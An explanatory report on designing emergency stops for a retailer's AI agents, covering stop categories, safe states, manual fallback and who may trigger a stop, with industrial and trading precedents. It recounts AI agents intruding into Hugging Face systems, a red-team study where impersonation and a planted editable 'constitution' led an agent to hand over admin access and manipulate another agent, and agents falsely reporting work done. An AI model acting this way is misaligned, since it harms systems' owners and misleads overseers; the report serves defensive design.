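CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch, which the security company announced in November 2026, comes closer to an emergency control. Besides preventing restarts, it lets an authorised administrator stop a running agent and cut off its access to the organisation's network, and it records each of these actions. In the announcement, CrowdStrike says the product is available immediately but will stop agents "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", which is the computer where the agent runs. DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch* also describes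 endpoint termination as a planned feature. Until that feature is available, an agent that acts without using the gateway may keep running, although losing network access would limit what it can do.

In these products, an administrator or a fixed threshold determines which agent to stop. A few use broader automatic triggers. According to TechRadar, Trust3 AI's product can stop an agent whose security score falls below a set level.

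Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, thinks the emphasis on stopping is misplaced. He told Cybernews, in *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time", and proving afterwards what it did. An organisation-wide switch means nobody has to choose between agents, but somebody still has to notice that something is wrong. A faster switch would not have prevented the payments the refund agent made before anyone used it. If the duplicates began at 13:00, there were 720 of these, as many as the slowest token would allow afterwards.

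### Stopping an intrusion without knowing its source

An incident in July 2026 tested stopping and detection separately. Over a weekend, an autonomous AI system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own monitoring flagged the intrusion. Staff removed the intruder's access, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and replaced credentials. When Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind the attack.

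The agents were OpenAI's. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led the company to investigate and begin stopping the evaluation runs involved. It connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) adds that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked for the credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

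Hugging Face could not instruct the agents or shut down their model, but it stopped the intrusion by acting on machines and keys that it controlled. The retailer can do the same with its payment system while it is still looking for the faulty agent. OpenAI did control the model and the evaluation runs, but that control was of little use until someone recognised what the agents were doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

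This supports Parnes's view of where the difficulty lies. Hugging Face's improvements included alerts that reach a responder within minutes, any day of the week. The retailer could start with an alert for any order that receives a second refund.

### A drill

Feldgoise and colleagues recommend asking, before anyone orders a stop, how people will verify that it worked. The retailer can answer this by rehearsing the stop. It should use test orders whose refunds go to its own bank account, so that any payment that gets past the stop does no harm.

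The organisers then plant some difficult cases:

- an agent that is missing from the inventory
- a sub-agent with its own credentials
- a message that is already in a queue when the stop begins
- a price change scheduled for ten minutes after the stop
- a £120 refund awaiting approval, so that someone can press "approve" during the stop

The person who would use the switch in an emergency then uses the real switch, without help from the engineers who built it. An early drill can stop only test agents, but at least one later drill should cover all 40, because a smaller drill can't show which of the other agents the stop misses.

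**Time to last action** is the interval between the use of the switch and the last automated action that takes effect. Khan times an action at its "commit point", after which the tool cannot reverse it by itself. For a refund, this is the request that makes the payment. The retailer should therefore take the time from the payment company's records, since an orchestrator may report a run as cancelled while the payment is still going through. The clocks also need to agree, because a five-second error hides one refund.

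**Share of agents reached** is the number of agents whose attempted actions the stop blocked, divided by the number of agents that exist. Each agent has to attempt an action during the drill, because there is no way to tell whether the stop reached an idle one. The total includes the planted agent and any other unlisted agents found. If the stop blocks 38 of the 40 listed agents and misses the planted one, the share is 38 out of 41, or 93%.

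The organisers should also check that the right things kept working, including the checkout, the fraud check, the logs and the refund agent's suggestions.

Khan's standard for cancellation is a good basis for judging whether the system passes the test. It says that no further action may take effect once the system has reported the stop. The retailer's control panel should therefore show "stopping" for the first 30 seconds and "stopped" only after that. The system passes only if the stop reaches every agent and no refund goes out after the panel shows "stopped". Reaching 93% of the agents is a failure, since any of the three missed agents could be the one sending duplicates.

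Staff have to keep watching for longer than the stop could take to work on the slowest path. If any token lasts 60 minutes, a ten-minute drill cannot show that agents holding such tokens have stopped. At 12 refunds a minute, an hour-long drill would affect 720 automated refunds, so it makes sense to hold the full drill at a quiet time of day. Tokens that expire sooner would allow a shorter drill.

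Some test results will be unclear. Zhu and Wang allow three verdicts on a stop: the old authority can no longer cause any action, it still can, or the evidence is inconclusive. They never count missing evidence as success, even after a long wait.

| Verdict | What the drill found | What the retailer does next |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The stop blocked an attempt by every agent, and outside records show no later action | Repeats the drill after any major change |
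| Fail | An action took effect after "stopped", or an agent was out of reach | Finds the path, closes it and repeats the drill |
| Undetermined | An agent attempted nothing, or a vendor supplied no record | Gets the missing evidence, and until then treats the agent as one the stop cannot reach |

Undetermined results are most likely to come from agents that vendors run on their own servers. Before giving such an agent permission to make payments, the retailer should ask the vendor for a timestamped record of every action and a way to block the next one.

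## What happens to work already under way

When the gateway starts refusing the refund agent's requests on Tuesday, some of the agent's tasks are half done. Suppose that an average of five seconds pass between the payment company accepting a refund and the agent marking the order as refunded. At 12 refunds a minute, one refund is in that gap on average. A ceiling of 1 blocks the agent's next request, which would have marked the order. The customer has the money, but the order is still not marked as refunded. At 14:20 a member of staff working through the queue by hand refunds it again, so the stop has caused another duplicate refund.

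Stopping abruptly can be dangerous even for simple machines. An escalator that halts instantly can throw its riders forward, so engineers use a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which Perez describes as slowing the steps gradually. The emergency button still stops the escalator at once, and pressing it needlessly can injure people.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which differ in what happens to the power to the actuators (the motors and other parts that make the machine move). The table gives the machine definitions from Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* and a software equivalent for each.

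| Category | In a machine | In software |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the actuators goes off at once | The gateway refuses every request immediately, whatever stage a task has reached |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop under power, and then the power goes off | Agents start nothing new, tasks already begun get a fixed time to reach a safe state, and then the gateway refuses everything |
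| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop and the power stays on | Agents finish or park their tasks and wait, with their permissions intact |

A category 0 stop is called "uncontrolled" because the machine may keep coasting after it loses power. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of a machine's working area until it has coasted to a stop. Similarly, a payment request that has already left the gateway may still go through after the AI system is stopped.

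Category 2 stops are unsuitable for emergencies. According to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor maker wenglor, they are only for changing a machine's operating mode, not for shutting it down in danger. Many "pause" buttons for agents are category 2 stops. They leave the agent's permissions intact while it waits, so a single mistaken signal can start it paying again. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, and the choice between them depends on a risk assessment of the machine, according to *Emergency stop considerations*, from a manual by the motor manufacturer JVL.

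The categories concern power to the actuators. An agent's actuators are the tools it uses to change things, and a ceiling of 1 cuts those off. The ceiling is therefore not category 2, even though the models keep running and suggesting refunds, just as a machine's control panel can stay lit after its motors have lost power.

The retailer should use category 0 for new payments and category 1 for tasks already begun. Its control panel shows "stopping" for the 30 seconds the gateway may take to detect the flag. Another ten seconds would let most interrupted refunds reach the order system, and the panel would show "stopped" after 40 seconds. During those ten seconds, the gateway refuses every payment but allows a short list of finishing steps, such as marking an order as refunded. People should write that list in advance, operation by operation, because an agent that could decide what counted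 as finishing might finish the whole queue. The deadline is needed because a task that never finished would otherwise keep the stop from taking full effect.

### A safe state for each kind of task

The EU's AI Act requires certain systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez points out that the Act never defines the phrase. The retailer therefore has to decide what a safe state is for each kind of task.

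| At 14:00 | Safe state | Step that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| A £38 refund, paid but not recorded | The order shows the refund, so nobody pays it again | Finish |
| A price update, with 1,150 of 2,000 prices changed | Every product has its old price | Roll back |
| A return that the agent has refunded twice | The retailer has recovered the second payment or written it off | Compensate |
| An email in the queue for sending | The email stays unsent until someone has read it | Hold |
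| A £120 refund awaiting approval | The request stays open and unpaid | Hold |

Ten seconds will not be enough to record every refund, so the gateway should keep its own log. It writes one entry before it sends a payment request and another when the payment company replies. If the log shows a request without a reply, the order may or may not have been refunded, so the order system locks it until someone has checked the payment company's records.

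The pricing agent is normally idle at 14:00, but suppose a manager started an extra run at 13:55 to replace a 20% voucher with lower prices. A £60 jacket that costs £48 with the voucher will be repriced at £48 without it. The agent changes all the prices first and cancels the voucher last. If the stop comes after the jacket is repriced but before the voucher is cancelled, customers can still use the voucher and pay £38.40, which is £9.60 less than under either the old or the new pricing.

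Rolling back is better than finishing here, because the other 850 changes would come from an agent that may have caused the fault. The ceiling prevents the agent from restoring the prices itself, so a member of staff loads the copy that the price system saved at 13:55. In a better design, the price system would collect all the changes in a draft and publish them together with the end of the voucher, so a stop before publication would leave the shop as it was, with nothing to repair.

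Holding an email usually does little harm, whereas sending one that wrongly promises a refund creates a new problem. Held emails need an expiry time, because a restart the next morning might release one that says "sale ends tonight". Staff should send anything urgent by hand, such as a warning about a dangerous product.

### Undoing what has already taken effect

Rolling back works well inside a single database, where a transaction takes effect completely or not at all, and the software can abandon it at any time before the final "commit".

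When an agent handles a customer's return, it books a courier, adds the item to the warehouse's stock, pays the refund and emails the customer. These steps involve several systems that commit separately, so the warehouse's database can't cancel a payment at the bank. Programmers therefore write a compensating transaction for each step, which is a new action that offsets it.

| Step | Compensating transaction |
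|---|---|
| Book the courier | Cancel the booking |
| Add the item to stock | Remove it from stock |
| Pay the refund | Ask the customer to return the money, or charge the card |
| Email the customer | Send a correction |

If the task fails after the second step, the software undoes the steps in reverse order, removing the item from stock and then cancelling the courier. It makes sense to put the hardest steps to reverse last, so that most failures happen before them.

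Compensation does not restore the original situation. The customer's statement shows both payments, the customer may have spent the money, and an unexpected £38 charge will lead to complaints. A compensating transaction can also fail or go out twice. To prevent repeats, each action can carry a unique reference, and the receiving system can ignore any request whose reference it has already received. If Tuesday's duplicates came from payment software repeating requests, these references would have prevented them.

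Compensating transactions are automated actions too, so the ceiling blocks agents from making them. That is the right result on Tuesday, because if the refund agent misjudged which payments were duplicates, it would take money back from customers who were owed it. The agent can still list the apparent duplicates for a person to check.

Some effects have no compensating transaction. If a customer has read an email containing someone else's address, the disclosure can't be undone, and a deleted file with no copy can't be restored. Perez would defer finality by having the law require an interval between certain instructions and their irreversible effects. For instance, a bank would hold a transfer before settlement, or a deleted file would remain recoverable. He would limit this to actions whose potential harm justifies the delay, and make exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous.

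The retailer could do this without waiting for a law. If it held each refund for ten minutes, staff could still cancel 120 of them at 14:00. If the duplicates began at 13:00, staff could check those 120 before the money was sent, leaving 600 of the hour's 720 refunds to check afterwards. Customers often wait days for a refund to reach their account, so they would hardly notice the delay.

### When stopping removes a safeguard

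Chemical plants show why the order of a shutdown matters. A running plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive materials under control, and cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause a runaway reaction or a toxic release. Perez explains that engineers therefore plan the shutdown sequence in advance and build several layers of protection. Operators respond to alarms. If a measurement crosses a set limit, sensors and valves automatically bring the plant to a defined safe state. Relief valves and physical containment are the backup if that fails. In a common design, losing power or a signal also moves the plant towards its safe state.

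The retailer's shorter sequence blocks new payments, lets the records catch up, and then withdraws the agents' credentials. Withdrawing the credentials for the order system first would create the unrecorded refunds that the ten-second interval is meant to prevent.

In 2013 a shutdown that followed the rules led to a disaster in Quebec. On the evening of 5 July an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*, he applied seven hand brakes and left one locomotive running, whose compressor supplied the air brakes that were helping to hold the train. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions, and the fire went out. Air then leaked slowly from the brakes. Shortly before 1 a.m. the train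 began to roll towards Lac-Mégantic, seven miles away, where it derailed and exploded, killing 47 people.

Two safeguards should have held the train after the compressor stopped. Railway rules required the hand brakes to hold the train on their own, which would have taken at least 17 and possibly 26. The engineer tested the hand brakes with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the test falsely showed that the hand brakes were enough. The cars also had automatic brakes that apply when air pressure falls, but the pressure fell by only about one pound per square inch a minute, too slowly to trigger them. The people at the scene were unlikely to notice any of this. The board's full *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* adds that the railway tried and failed to reach an employee with locomotive experience, and sent a track foreman instead.

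One of the retailer's 40 agents might have a similar role to the compressor, such as removing products from the online shop when a supplier recalls them. A stop would halt that agent too, and the shop would keep selling a recalled kettle that catches fire. The retailer could avoid this by having the checkout refuse any product on the recall list. Like the fraud check, this is a block, so it can keep running during a stop. Otherwise, a named person has to take over the job within minutes. The list of agents should therefore record what gets worse when each one stops, and how quickly. Slow harms need particular attention, since an alarm that detects sudden changes may miss a few bad orders an hour.

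A rehearsal can produce the same kind of false pass as the engineer's. If some agents are still doing part of the work unnoticed while staff practise working without them, the staff will appear able to cope even if they can't.

### Who does the agents' work, and for how long

The agent was paying 720 refunds an hour. Suppose a member of staff needs two minutes to pay one by hand with the agent's suggested amount, and four minutes without it. Keeping up would take 24 people with the suggestions, but the retailer has eight available. The time they can cover is:

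hours of cover = largest acceptable backlog ÷ (new refunds per hour − refunds staff can pay per hour)

The retailer might set the largest acceptable backlog at the number of requests those eight people could clear in one ten-hour shift once the agent was handling new ones again.

| | Ceiling of 1, with suggestions | Ceiling of 0, without |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds that eight people can pay per hour | 240 | 120 |
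| Growth of the backlog per hour | 480 | 600 |
| Largest acceptable backlog | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| Hours of cover | 5 | 2 |

These figures are invented, and the busy rate would not last all night, but they show how much the agent's suggestions help during a stop. Staff can cope until 19:00 with them and only until 16:00 without them. Before starting on the queue, staff should pay one refund and check the payment company's records, in case the payment software is sending the duplicates.

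The pricing agent's work is harder to do by hand but easier to postpone. One person would need 33 hours to change 2,000 prices at a minute each. Leaving Monday's prices in place costs some profit, but staff can correct the few that matter most, so this fallback could last for days.

Perez proposes a legal duty for organisations that people depend on, such as hospitals, banks and utilities, to maintain a defined minimum service during an AI interruption. A hospital, for example, would have to be able to triage patients but could work more slowly than usual. The retailer can set its own minimum, perhaps by paying the largest and oldest refunds first.

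The same plan would help if the stop came from outside. ITPro warns that a kill switch imposed on AI developers could disrupt daily work at the companies that use their models, and urges those companies to plan for it. A retailer that lost its model would also lose the suggested amounts, so it should plan for two hours of cover, not five. It should keep the instructions for manual work where staff can read them without an agent's help. Staff who joined after the retailer introduced the refund agent may never have paid a refund by hand, so they need practice as well as instructions.

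### One blunt stop or graded restrictions

Some practitioners think an organisation should rarely stop everything. Olivier (2026), in *It's a dimmer switch, not a kill switch*, argues that organisations now depend on work done by agents, so stopping them suddenly can cause a second incident. The agent loses track of what it was doing, someone has to get up at 3 a.m. to finish the job, and in a hospital a queue of patient referrals stops moving. He would instead narrow an agent's permissions step by step, by removing its access to the most sensitive systems, making it read-only, or requiring approval above a certain value. If the trouble continues, staff keep narrowing the permissions until the agent can do almost nothing, which gives the rest of the organisation time to adjust. Olivier's post promotes his company's software for controlling permissions, but the disruptions he describes are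 real.

Callahan's *Kill Switches for Autonomous AI Agents* similarly proposes eight levels of stop, covering a single run, a session with all its sub-agents, a type of work, a tool, a model, an identity, a budget and the whole platform. The global stop is a last resort. An operator who knows a switch will halt 40 agents may also hesitate to use it, and duplicates keep going out in the meantime.

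Regulators' experience gives this side some support. Perez notes that when the US road safety regulator recalled two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature, every car stayed on the road and the fix was a software update that added alerts and restrictions. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster, the US government halted all deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked what it called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then issued a second order to the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

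The argument for a blunt stop is that staff need to know what has gone wrong before they can choose a graded restriction, and on Tuesday they don't. Requiring approval above a certain value wouldn't stop £38 duplicates. Blocking one tool may not help either, since Perez warns that an agent's program may retry, switch to another tool or send the task through a different channel. A single stop is also easier to rehearse. With four levels for each of 40 agents, there are about a million billion billion combinations of settings, and staff could practise only a handful.

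In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded every Boeing 737 MAX under its authority before anyone had established the cause. Regulators in China and Europe had already done the same. The American order took effect immediately but let aircraft in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing". This precedent weakens one of Olivier's objections, because a category 1 stop can likewise cover all 40 agents and still leave few tasks half done. A ceiling of 1 also resembles the read-only mode he suggests for a single agent.

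His objection about lost service still stands, and how much it matters depends on the organisation. Graded restrictions suit a fault with a known source, such as one agent that has started offering overly generous refunds, particularly if the harm builds slowly and staff can reverse it. A global stop suits a fault whose source is unknown and which does damage faster than people can investigate, if the manual fallback can handle the work during the stop. The retailer meets those conditions at 14:00, with up to £36,000 an hour going out in refunds and five hours of cover. A hospital whose agents route urgent referrals might have only minutes of cover, so it should prepare narrower stops for those agents and keep enough trained staff on duty to continue the work during a global one.

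## Who may use the switch, and on what evidence

Someone on the refund desk may know about the duplicates for most of an hour before the head of operations acts at 14:00. Suppose a clerk notices the same name twice at 13:10 but cannot stop the refunds. If half of the 12 refunds a minute are duplicates and each duplicate costs £40, the retailer loses £240 a minute, or £12,000 by 14:00.

Perez breaks the design of any stop into four questions: what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. The table gives his answers for an escalator and a chemical plant, and applies the same questions to the retailer.

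| Question | Escalator | Chemical plant | The retailer's 40 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can people stop? | The steps, at once | The process, in a set order | All automated actions, with a few seconds to finish records |
| Who may stop it? | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | A few named people for all 40 agents, and any employee for the agent they work with |
| What evidence is enough? | A hazard that anyone can see | A reading beyond a limit fixed in advance | Several duplicates in the payment company's records, even if nobody knows the cause |
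| Whose knowledge counts? | Any bystander's | Certified experts' and officials' | The refund desk's as well as the engineers' |

Perez finds that the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator of an AI agent can each stop only part of the system, and that none of them has the authority to stop all of it. The retailer's problem is smaller, because it only has to stop actions taken in its own name. But it buys some of its agents from vendors, and IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to push the button when AI is part of a company's software. The customer should, because it loses the money and can see the duplicates.

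### Stops that nobody used

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. According to Perez, surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee pressed it at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later. Indifference does not fully explain the delay. Two riders tried to help by briefly pulling at him, but they did not think of the button or did not feel entitled to use it.

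The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. One rescue can't prove that the campaign worked, particularly after so much publicity about the death, but a reminder costs little and the retailer could run one too.

Trained professionals also leave stops unused. If an aircraft's approach to landing is unstable, for example too fast or too high, airline rules require the pilot to "go around", meaning climb away and try again. A Flight Safety Foundation report by Blajev and Curtis (2017), which Perez cites, found that pilots do this in only about 3% of unstable approaches, even though they know the rule and have the controls in their hands. Most unstable approaches presumably end in a safe landing, so pilots learn that carrying on is fine. A refund team could learn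 the same lesson from fifty correct refunds in a row. Aviation has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

Operators at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, misread the high-pressure alarms that began to sound at 2:51 a.m. on 15 November 2014. They blamed a long-standing problem with liquid, mostly water, collecting in the same pipework. The real cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, which killed four workers. Double refunds at the retailer can also have a harmless explanation, because a customer who returns two items from one order properly receives two payments. Refund staff would soon learn to ignore an alert that fired for every such order, so it should fire only when two refunds match on the order, the item and the amount.

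### Stops that nobody should have made

Making a stop control easier to use also makes it easier to misuse. Washington's transit authority did not publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters, and put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. Greater Anglia, an English train operator, counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, about 19 minutes per use. The usual remedy is a penalty. London's railway byelaws impose a fine for using an emergency system "without reasonable cause", which leaves honest mistakes unpunished.

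A penalty works only if the operator can identify who used the stop. Perez notes that open access to an escalator button can make this impossible. Software can easily record a name, but the name may be false.

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents in a live laboratory environment. One agent, Ash, took instructions from its owner, Chris, over the chat service Discord. A researcher changed their display name to "Chris" and asked for privileged actions. In the channel where Ash and the researcher had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed, and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange. There, Ash accepted the name, complied with an order to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and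 settings, and handed over administrative access.

An organisation normally wants an agent to obey a stop command. Ash's mistake was to infer authority from a display name and a tone of voice. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, but warn that this works only on platforms that have such IDs. More generally, they conclude that systems remain open to this attack if they rely on the identity a person presents instead of cryptographic proof or multi-factor authentication.

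Agents can also try to stop each other without permission. In another test, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow a "constitution" kept in an online document that the researcher could edit, and later added an "Agents' Security Test Day" to it. When reminded of the date, Ash tried to make another agent shut down by sending it a manipulative email. At the retailer, an agent that detects duplicate refunds should be able to recommend a stop, but the software that sets the flag should accept the order only from a person.

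### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Automated trading is the closest mature example of a firm-wide stop. Trading firms run many programs at once, each acting faster than a person can follow, and regulators have had rules about stopping them for over a decade. One firm's failure to stop in time is also well documented.

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes what happened on 1 August 2012. (Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.) The firm's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Knight had written new code for the router, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. The new code reused a flag that had once switched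 on Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the server without the new code, the flag therefore started Power Peg.

Power Peg had originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold as many shares as the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the program that counted the shares and did not retest the rest. The old function could no longer detect when an order was complete, so, like the retailer's agent, it kept repeating transactions that had already been made. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute.

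Knight's staff had evidence before the market opened. From 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a limit of $2 million. But the monitoring program did not display the limit, raised no automatic alert and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the trades behind the position were coming from.

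The technology team then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and Power Peg started on those as well. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident, and that its technologists needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

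If the losses grew evenly, disconnecting after ten minutes would have prevented more than three-quarters of them. The size of the unexplained position was reason enough to disconnect, even before anyone understood Power Peg. The retailer should therefore instruct staff to stop the system before diagnosing the fault, and forbid them to change the software while refunds are still going out.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

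### What the trading rules require

That rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, relies mainly on automatic controls. Its text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), does not mention a kill switch. Brokers with access to the market must reject orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, orders of an unreasonable price or size, and orders that appear to be duplicates. Only people the broker has approved may use the trading systems, and the financial controls must stay under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

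The European Union's rule adds a stop for people to use. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have "kill functionality", which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it uses in an emergency. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order.

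One firm asked whether this meant connecting all its systems to a single button. *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, says it does not. A firm may combine switches and procedures, as long as a single decision can withdraw all its orders or any subset of them. This is a looser standard than a single human action, since a dozen people might have to carry out one decision. It suits a firm with many unconnected systems, but at the rate Knight was losing money, each extra minute of telephoning would have cost $10 million.

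The European Commission's regulation also requires compliance staff, who check that the firm obeys the law, to have access to the kill function or be in contact at all times with someone who does. Risk and compliance staff must have enough authority to challenge the people who run the algorithms. The regulation separates trading desks from these supporting functions so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading, and aims to reduce dependence on any one person or unit.

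| Trading rule | Equivalent at the retailer |
|---|---|
| Reject orders that look like duplicates (US) | The payment system refuses a second refund for the same item |
| Reject orders beyond a firm-wide limit (US) | The gateway refuses refunds above a total for the hour |
| Keep the controls under the firm's own control (US) | The retailer, not a vendor, holds the flag |
| Withdraw all orders, or any subset, by one decision (EU) | One switch covers all 40 agents, and others cover single agents |
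| Know who is responsible for each order (EU) | Each payment record names the agent and its owner |
| Keep compliance staff in contact with someone who can use the stop (EU) | The fraud team can reach such a person at any hour |

Trading venues have their own kill function. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks because it is technically unable to cancel them itself, or if the order book contains erroneous duplicates. The retailer could ask its payment company for a similar service, which would still work if the retailer's own gateway failed.

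Trading is an easier case than the retailer's in some ways. Orders are much alike, and a firm can measure its losses in money almost at once. The EU's kill function covers only unfilled orders. It can't reverse completed trades or stop a faulty router from sending new orders, so someone would have to switch off the router as well. However, the regulation's testing rules require that algorithms can be switched off where necessary in stressed markets.

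### Anyone may ask, a few may order

Perez describes a kitchen in which an AI agent lets a connected oven overheat, and the only person present is a child with no account on the system. The child is best placed to act but has no permission to. American industrial law long had a similar gap. Federal rules assign the emergency shutdown of a hazardous process to "qualified operators". Workers who see the danger first have only the right to refuse work that they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury, and the plant can keep running after they walk away.

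California changed this for its oil refineries after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. Refinery employers must let any employee who sees a danger recommend shutting down all or part of the process, and must let the qualified operator who runs that unit order the shutdown. This uses what every employee knows but leaves the decision to someone who knows what the shutdown will do.

*Distributed Kill Switch*, an anonymous wiki page about a Gartner talk of May 2026, goes further and recommends that everyone who works with an agent be able to halt it immediately, without giving a reason at the time. It warns against making the chief information officer the only person with a switch. Its example is Luyan Industries, a Chinese maker of car electronics, which reportedly gave every team member a "one-vote veto" over projects and agents and saw much better results. The page acknowledges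 that nobody has independently confirmed those results, so they are poor evidence. Its reasoning about scope is more useful. Many people can have the authority to stop a single task, because a mistake does little harm, but only a few should be able to stop a whole line of business.

A rough calculation supports this division. Suppose the retailer has 500 employees and each would use the organisation-wide switch wrongly once in ten years. If everyone had access, there would be 50 false stops a year, or about one a week. If only six people had access and made mistakes at the same rate, there would be one about every 20 months, though six people see far less of the business than 500 do.

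The retailer can combine the two approaches. Any clerk on the refund desk may stop the refund agent, and anyone in the company may request the full stop by pressing one button. The request goes to whichever authorised person is on duty, who has two minutes to accept or decline before it passes to the next. On Tuesday the clerk could have stopped the refund agent at 13:10. Any duplicates after that would have been evidence that the fault lay elsewhere, and a good reason to request the full stop.

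Anyone who asks for a stop must get an answer. Trains in Britain have a similar arrangement, in which a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park on the London Underground, and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little or no response and could not open the doors, so about 13 of them, including children, climbed out of the ends of the carriages onto the track. An employee who asks for a stop and gets no answer may also improvise, perhaps by changing a shared password and locking out the people who need it. The request button should show who has received the request and what they have decided.

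### How sure a person has to be

The head of operations can stop at once or spend 30 minutes investigating first. If the agents are at fault, waiting costs 30 more minutes of duplicates, or £7,200. If they are not, stopping at once disrupts the business for nothing. Suppose that a needless stop costs £1,800 in staff time and delayed work. Stopping at once is the better choice when the chance that the agents are at fault exceeds:

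threshold = cost of a false stop ÷ (cost of a false stop + cost of waiting)

Here the threshold is 1,800 ÷ 9,000, or 20%. The head of operations should therefore stop the agents even while thinking they are probably not at fault. For a fault that loses only £200 in half an hour, such as slightly wrong prices on slow-selling goods, the threshold rises to 90%, so it makes sense to investigate first. At Knight, ten minutes of waiting cost about $100 million. Even if a needless disconnection had cost $1 million, a 1% suspicion would have justified it.

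The formula leaves out harm that is hard to express in money, such as a leak of customers' addresses. It also treats each stop separately, so it ignores how frequent false stops make people slower to believe the next alarm. It is most useful before an incident, when managers can agree on rough figures and turn them into a plain rule. For refunds, the rule might be that five matching duplicates within ten minutes justify a stop, whatever the cause.

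The count should come from the payment company, because a refund agent's own statement that it has paid each customer once is weak evidence. In several of the tests by Shapira and colleagues, agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system showed that they had not.

### When software should pull the switch

People are unreliable monitors of processes that rarely go wrong. Perez, whose study of 1,213 AI incidents found no stop in about 80% of them, reviews research showing that people's attention fades when a job rarely requires action, and that they defer to a machine even when it is wrong. Some harm also builds up through steps that each look reasonable. In a study he cites (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026), an automatic monitor predicted about 95% of an agent's violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened.

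Automatic triggers make so many decisions that even a low error rate produces frequent false alarms. A program that checks the refunds once a minute makes 1,440 checks a day. If one check in 1,000 raises a false alarm, there will be about ten false alarms a week. A retailer would not let such a program stop all 40 agents, and staff would soon switch the program off.

The consequences of a trigger should therefore match its reliability. Refusing one duplicate payment does almost no harm when the rule is wrong, so the payment system can do it automatically every time, as Rule 15c3-5 requires of brokers. Five duplicates within ten minutes can automatically stop the refund agent. At six duplicates a minute, the agent would be stopped in less than a minute, whereas the clerk's report took 50 minutes to reach someone who could act. A person should normally decide whether to stop everything, because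 a person can consider what else the stop would disrupt.

The pricing agent also runs at night, when few people are awake, so nights need a different rule. In 1898, staff of London's Metropolitan Railway warned approaching trains of an obstruction by placing small explosive charges on the rails. A driver who heard one had to stop, and had to treat the lack of any further signal as a danger signal. The retailer can treat silence the same way, by having a serious alarm call the people on duty and start the full stop automatically if none of them answers within five minutes. If stopping an agent could itself endanger someone, it needs a person on duty instead of an automatic stop.

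### Authority, authentication and blame

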